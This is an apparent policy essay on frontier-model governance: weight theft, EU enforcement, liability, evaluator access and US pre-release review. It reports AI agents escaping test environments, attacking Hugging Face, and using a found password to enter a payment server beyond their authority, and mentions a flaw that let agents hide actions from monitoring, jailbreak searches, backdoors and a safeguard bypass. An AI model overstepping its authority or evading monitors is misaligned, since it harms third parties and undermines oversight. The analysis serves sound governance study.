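If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the provider can't enforce any tier's conditions on the thief, because the identity checks, classifiers, records and power to revoke access are parts of its service, not of the weights. For example, a thief who took the weights behind Claude Fable 5.1 would also have the restricted Mythos 5.1, because the two differ only in their safeguards. The stolen model would still have its trained refusals, but the thief could remove those cheaply.

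Stealing access to a model does less damage than stealing its weights. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says a handful of users from a private online forum reportedly used Mythos Preview without permission. According to Fortune, they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic could still cut off this access once it found it, as long as nobody had copied the weights.

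RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and breaking into servers. It defines five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Roughly what they can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
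| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The best of those agencies, when the weights are a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Many of the first steps are organisational. A developer should keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer employees access, and guard against theft by those who still have it. SL5 also requires isolated networks and special hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights. RAND thought no company could reach this level at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

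RAND also recommends physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the files are so large. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. A thief could send that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 11 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it would take seven and a half days, which gives the security team a fair chance to notice the theft.

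Developers have claimed protection somewhere in the middle of this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security standard was meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated state agencies. That is closest to SL3. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework refer directly to RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for models with certain dangerous cyber or weapons-related abilities and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These recommendations do not show what security the company has reached.

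Outsiders can't easily check a developer's defences against theft, because publishing the details would help thieves. An independent auditor could test the defences in private and publish only the level of security they reach.

### What the European Commission can do

Public authorities can also act against a provider that manages its model badly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

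Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking its own duties, giving misleading answers or refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. These fines do not apply to a tester who misuses a model.

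The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that doesn't comply. The provider of a hosted model could block European customers the same day, but a developer of open weights could only remove the files from its own page and ask other websites to do the same.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall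 picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Some news outlets called this an investigation in October, but on 9 November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step. On 2 December, Mätzler still cited the requests for information as the sign that enforcement had begun. The Commission therefore appears not to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers by early December.

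The Commission's authority over the escaped agents is also in dispute. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies could challenge this reading in court. If they won, the Commission would have little power over a model before its release, when its developer knows least about how it behaves.

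### When an agent exceeds its user's authority

A provider checks the people and organisations it admits to a tier, but an AI agent can break the rules even if all of them are honest. In several incidents in 2026, agents went beyond the limits people had set for them, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that this had happened when two outside partners tested its models.

Suppose an honest tester tells an agent to examine a client's online shop. The agent finds a password there that also opens a server at the client's payment company, and it logs in. The tester didn't ask for this, and the payment company had not agreed to a test.

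The provider's contract puts most of the responsibility on the customer. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their approved scope, and its definition of cyber abuse includes activity "in excess of granted authorization". The August terms also made the customer responsible for everything that happened under its approved logins. If an outsider claimed money from OpenAI because of a use that broke the terms, the customer had to cover the cost, and the usual limits on the customer's liability did not apply. The terms excused only government bodies that the law forbids to make such promises.

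The payment company has not agreed to any of this, so it can sue the testing firm, OpenAI or both. If it won $5 million from OpenAI, OpenAI could try to recover the whole sum from the firm, which has six employees and probably couldn't pay. The firm might also argue that a fault in the model caused the break-in, and a court would have to decide whether the firm had "used" its login when an agent acted unasked.

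The tester may well have committed no crime, because hacking laws generally require intent. In a civil case, a court would probably ask whether the firm had been careless, for instance by giving the agent unrestricted access to the internet. Neither company could easily blame the agent, because software is not a legal person. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. But that was a small claim about bad information, and the airline ran the chatbot itself, so the case offers little guidance on how to divide the cost between a user and a developer.

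Ball's draft federal bill would direct the court to consider who had material control of the agent, in practice and in law. The firm could have restricted the agent's connections or watched it work. OpenAI trained the model and could have interrupted the session. Both had some control, so the test would not settle how to divide the cost.

It seems fair to hold the firm responsible for the permissions it gave the agent. If the agent got around limits that a careful user had set, the developer should bear more of the cost, because the user can't inspect or retrain the model. Developers may reply that they can't know which systems each client has agreed to have tested. The firm could partly address this with a firewall, separate from the model, that allows connections only to permitted addresses. Anthropic already requires controls on outgoing connections for Red Team Access. Such a firewall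 would probably have kept the agent out of the payment company's server, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from deleting the client's own database.

One pending case doesn't raise the question of how to divide liability, because the developer was running the agents itself. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

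The state wants court orders, the return of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to the complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more than the penalties.

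No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported. If California wins, other developers will have good reason to expect liability for agents they run themselves. The payment company would still have to argue about how much of its loss the testing firm should bear, because OpenAI had no customer to share the blame in the Hugging Face case, so a ruling there wouldn't settle how to divide it.

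## What access do auditors and independent researchers need?

Courts usually step in after harm has occurred, but outside testers can find faults earlier, sometimes before release. These testers often need more access than a paying user has, because they want to know not only whether the model works but also what it could do if somebody got past its safeguards or stole its weights. If a hosted model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, a tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether it is unable to explain this or has only been trained to refuse.

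### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of access to a model, plus access to information about how the developer built it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers only | Does the product, as sold, explain how to make a toxin when a user asks? |
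| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, or activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt) | How likely is a dangerous answer that comes up once in 100,000 tries? |
| White-box | The whole model, with freedom to retrain it | What could a thief do with the weights? |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Did the developer know about a fault and release the model anyway? |

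In the grey-box example, a tester who could only send prompts would have to repeat the request about 300,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer. With access to the probabilities, the tester could instead calculate the chance of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. The overall chance of getting those instructions may be higher, because the model could also phrase them differently.

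A tester with access to the whole model can also use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A program can use them to search for prompts that defeat the model's refusals, often strings of gibberish that no person would think of. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on an open-weight model.

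Looking inside a model can also give evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose a tester worries that a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. Prompting the model can turn up examples, but finding none proves little. If a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't using that information. This isn't conclusive, since a better classifier might succeed.

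*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing, which it treats as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box testing produces evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access, according to the paper. An auditor who had every document but couldn't run the model would have to guess how it behaves. Treating black-box testing as a minimum is compatible with the case for deeper access.

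### Levels for outside evaluators

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL) that combine access to the model with information and time.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
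|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, including from versions without refusal training or classifiers, and the model's written reasoning | Also word probabilities, classifier responses and retraining on the tester's own data | Also activations, gradients and direct access to the classifiers |
| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, the broad topics in its training data, and its safeguards | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
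| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Larger jumps, where the decision to release depends on the results |

Even AL1 gives much more access than an ordinary account. AL2 includes some retraining, which Casper and colleagues count as a white-box method. An auditor who reports only "grey-box access" therefore leaves readers unsure what the testers could do. A list of the methods the testers used would be clearer.

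Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 feasible for frontier developers, but evaluators have often had too little time even for AL1. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run tests it already has, but it can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. But longer testing can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, leaving evaluators to test a version nobody will use.

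More of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, is very hard to find with prompts alone, even for a tester who has the entire training set. Extensive documentation is also of little use to a team without time to read it.

### Protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who ask a model dangerous questions may break the terms of service and lose their accounts unless they have an agreement with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) mentions public-interest researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

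They want companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who tests a model in good faith and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. In the US, companies would waive claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main hacking law, and under a copyright law against breaking digital locks. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for such research, and to restore any they suspend by mistake.

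In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone. The company would not be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

The legal promise should carry little risk for an honest company, because anyone who breaks the rules loses the protection, and criminal law still applies. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a good-faith request for help with a nerve agent looks much like a malicious one, and the company can't take back the answer.

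Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance. Each body would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them. Approval in advance seems the better choice for weapons research, while a review afterward is probably enough for someone testing a model for bias.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading an early draft. It extended its legal protection for ordinary security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta still reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

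Most of the later progress seems to have come through agreements with chosen evaluators, which don't help researchers without such an agreement. Trusted access programmes don't solve this problem either, because they mainly serve security and biology professionals, and the higher cyber tiers largely exclude individuals.

### What government evaluators get

FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing arrangement in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and the UK institute several versions of their classifiers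 and details such as known weaknesses.

Evaluators need time as well as access, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows. CAISI had early access to the agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and later tested the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to attackers. After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the systems that the agent could reach in that session. If CAISI had had only a few days, it might have reported that the flaws were harmless.

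These agreements are voluntary, like the federal review framework of June 2026, so a company that dislikes the findings could stop taking part.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and can read its documents and question its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and give the evaluators employee-level access.

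A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

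OpenAI had already run a three-week pilot in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. One of the flaws they found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

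On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised to share "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives more of the terms, which are considerably narrower than the terms METR has at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can use | What they can publish |
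|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | An office, company hardware and roughly the internal systems that Anthropic's risk teams use, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Their findings, with narrow redactions that they can dispute in public |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | A broad summary, with redactions that they cannot disclose independently |
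| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Findings, except those about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Goodfire will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so this could be an advance. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so the work looks partly like consulting.

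Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, less than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. The published terms support their complaint, though the researchers may hold a grudge.

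Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. But if a company ignored one of its safety rules, an employee's account might be the only evidence. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### Trade secrets and the evaluators' independence

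Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A tester can use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a version without refusals could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The reported use of Mythos Preview by a contractor's group suggests that giving more outsiders access is risky.

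Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. Auditors, too, can be trained and bound by contract, as they are in finance. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR, for example, keeps its embedded team's work hidden even from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects.

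Researchers worry more about evaluators' dependence on the company under review, which usually chooses the evaluator, sets the scope and can decline to renew the arrangement. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. Evaluators who aren't paid by a company can still depend on it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies supply the access and model use it needs.

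Some evidence suggests that a dependent evaluator can still be critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a staff survey on AI use had too small a sample and insufficiently detailed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic had shared with METR. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. But one case can't show how a company would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

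Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could investigate a few important questions well.

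### Secure rooms and remote interfaces

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks without restricting evaluators to prompts, for example by having them work in a secure room at the company. OpenAI did this in its pilot, and the devices never left the premises. Casper and colleagues cite the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites.

A secure room works well for reading internal documents and interviewing staff. It makes files hard to copy, but it can't stop an evaluator from remembering a training method. This helps explain why Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture. A secure room also excludes most academics, who can't spend a month in San Francisco.

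The other way is a research API, through which a tester runs analyses on the developer's servers and gets back the results but not the weights. In one version, the tester has complete access to a mock model, designs the tests on it, and then submits them to run on the real model. A research API could serve many more people than a secure room could.

Even when the weights stay on the developer's server, a tester could reconstruct them from some of the results a research API returns. The developer must therefore be able to refuse certain requests, and Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes about those requests. Building an API that is both flexible and secure enough for thorough audits is still a research problem.

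A developer that runs the interface may see the tests. It could then train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Evaluators should therefore withhold some tests or use an interface that hides them from the developer.

Both arrangements allow deeper checks than an ordinary account does, though neither settles who chooses the evaluators. The OpenAI pilot also suggests that security and publication are separate issues. Escorts and company devices protected OpenAI's files, and would have protected them equally well if the evaluators had been free to disclose where OpenAI had redacted their report.

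Irene Solaiman, who devised the six-level scale of release and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders can't easily repeat a test run in a secure room on a model the company has since changed. A developer could keep the tested version available through a research API so that a second team, preferably one the developer didn't choose, could check the results.

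## Who decides who gets access: companies, governments or an independent body?

Companies usually decide whom to admit to their trusted access programmes and which evaluators check their models. In June 2026, the US government began to take part in these decisions. It invited developers to show it their models before release, ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models, and asked OpenAI to launch another model for a small group of partners. It did this before it had finished writing any rules for reviewing models.

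### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It allows the government up to 30 days with a model before its wider release. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, would have given the government 90 days. The final order also gave several agencies 60 days to design two things.

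The first is a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking and related cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
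- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview with partners, everyone else would get the model after about six weeks.

The order's tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model.

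Tech Policy Press reported that, before Trump signed the order, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. The order rules this out. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Like most executive orders, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company cannot use the order to challenge officials' decision to leave it off a partner list.

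The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned early on that the review periods and the trusted partner tier could become duties that companies feel they have to accept. The government pressured a developer within two weeks of the signing, though it used a different law.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

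The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor.

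Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

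The law firm considers this use of both grounds new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. That advice also leaves the department's later rule on chip rentals open to challenge. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter's licence requirement covered every foreigner in the world, Canadians as well as Russians.

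A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order before the end of the month, so the court may have little left to decide.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and Fable was shut down for 19, which is probably why both numbers appear in accounts.

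The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the US lifted the controls in exchange for security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often, so ordinary customers got a slightly more restricted model than before the order.

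Officials had some reason to act quickly. They had a report that the public could get past the safeguards on a model that was very capable at hacking, and they could not immediately tell how much the method allowed. A short pause also does little lasting damage, because a provider can switch a hosted model back on.

A ban on foreigners is a poor response to a flaw in a model's safeguards, because an American criminal could exploit the same flaw. The department seems to have chosen it because export law was the quickest power available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects more broadly that every current safeguard has some narrow weakness, so a government that recalled models for such weaknesses could recall any model. The company had also worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the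 government still issued the order three days after launch.

Officials and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score very low on added capability. The draft is a sensible start, but the companies writing it would also be scoring their own models, so a government would have good reason to want someone else to do it.

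### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still off, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

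OpenAI began the preview the next day. It is not entirely clear how much the government decided. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". If the memo is accurate, officials could keep a particular company out.

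OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The restrictions were over by 8 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed one.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

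Executive Order 14409, Lutnick's letter and OpenAI's preview all refer to trusted partners, but none of them explains how an organisation becomes one. Anthropic described the first group to regain access to Mythos 5 as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That probably includes a large electricity company, but a firm that writes billing software for hospitals could not tell whether it qualified.

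In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them. She calls this an industrial policy without accountability, because the government is in effect deciding which businesses get a better tool first. Two weeks' early access to a model that finds software flaws could help one security firm win contracts over a rival.

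The government has kept a role in at least one later programme, jointly reviewing applications for Anthropic's highest cyber tier. Applicants for that tier can at least read what Anthropic expects of them.

### The unpublished framework

The framework required by the June order was ready by early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House planned to discuss it with industry partners the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

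A coalition of groups from the left and right later asked the government to publish its secret AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only big companies had read it and that the government had largely left out developers of open-source models. A large developer could therefore prepare for a review, while a smaller competitor had to guess what the reviewers wanted.

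On 13 October, the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Nobody outside the process can therefore confirm that it applies only to closed models. The June order defines covered models by their cyber skills and does not distinguish between closed and open ones.

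The order's procedure suits hosted models better because it is built around releasing a model in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and finally to the public. Developers of open-weight models can follow the same sequence, as Z.ai partly did when it let security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing it. But as a Chinese company, Z.ai has little reason to show its models to the NSA.

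### Is the US process voluntary?

The administration says companies cooperate voluntarily and remain free to release what they like. The law mostly supports this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the June order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses. No public evidence shows that OpenAI would have broken a law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on the first day.

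Critics reply that a company can hardly refuse. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government forced its main competitor's best models off the market. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank, fears that a future administration could use the same powers against a company whose model it considers politically biased.

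The critics seem right that the pressure is real, and Michael's reported remark makes it hard to call the cooperation voluntary. But "licensing" is not quite the right word, because a proper licensing system would have specified what OpenAI had to submit, how long it had to wait and where it could appeal. The government got much of the control that a licensing law would give it, without the limits such a law would probably contain.

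De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of procedure. She points out that export rules have long had published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could do the same for AI. They have good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to fail them, but much less reason to hide which kinds of ability lead to a review.

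Her proposed review would have a fixed time limit and end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal to another government authority. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials used a specific legal power to stop it.

That default works fairly well for a hosted model, which the provider could still withdraw if it turned out to be dangerous. It is riskier for open weights, so the law could let reviewers of those models extend the deadline once if they told the developer what they still needed to test.

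### The White House accord

In late September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not decide who may use a model. The companies say they "believe" each of them "should" put four layers of controls and audits in place. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, notes that the firm word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly. The 3 December deadlines also concern internal controls and audits, not access.

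Audits could still affect access indirectly. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own rules might notice that it had admitted a large customer without the usual evidence. But neither the accord nor the deadlines give a rejected applicant anywhere to complain.

### Companies, governments and independent bodies

Many of the tier schemes rely on an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more generally in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can accept limits on how they build and deploy models, and that outsiders can verify and audit those limits. No independent certifier has a comparable role in the US events of 2026, so the last column of the table is partly a guess.

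| | Company | Government | Independent certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks for most applicants; can suspend an account at once | Can act the same day in an emergency, but took 18 days to lift its order on Anthropic | Slow to set up; one certificate could then serve several providers |
| Expertise | Knows the model and its safeguards best | Knows about threats that companies cannot see | Depends on whether it can hire good staff and get access to models |
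| Accountability | To owners and customers, and to regulators where the law applies | To courts, legislators and voters, if they can find out what it decided | To whoever wrote its charter |
| Appeal | Usually to the same company | None described for the trusted partner list | Can be built in from the start |
| Conflict of interest | Earns money from access and may dislike admitting competitors | May favour domestic firms, political allies or its own spies | May depend on fees from those it certifies |

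Of the three, only companies already handle applications in large numbers. If officials took two weeks to approve 100 applicants, they would need about 38 years to approve the 100,000 or more who may need advanced cyber tools. They could hire more people, but it isn't clear that the NSA should be checking whether a small testing firm has two certified employees.

However, companies also have the most direct financial interest in who gets access. A provider can lose money by turning away a large customer, and it gains nothing from admitting a start-up that wants to study its model to build a competitor. Applicants can't easily tell whether they were rejected for safety or business reasons, especially when the criteria are as vague as OpenAI's.

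Governments have conflicts of interest too. The NSA finds software flaws for espionage as well as defence, so it might not want every defender to have a model that finds the same flaws. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision about access, but outsiders cannot check decisions made in secret. De Mooy also cites reports that the administration told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

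A company can also try to use the government against a rival. There is no evidence that Amazon's researchers had a bad motive, and Amazon sells access to Claude, so it also lost something when the models were withdrawn. Still, if a single report from one company can get another company's product withdrawn within days, some company will eventually send one for the wrong reason.

An independent certifier could avoid some of these problems, but probably not all. If developers pay it, it may become lenient to keep their business. If the government pays, officials may influence it through its budget. The certifier would also need people who understand frontier models, and AI companies would offer many of them higher salaries.

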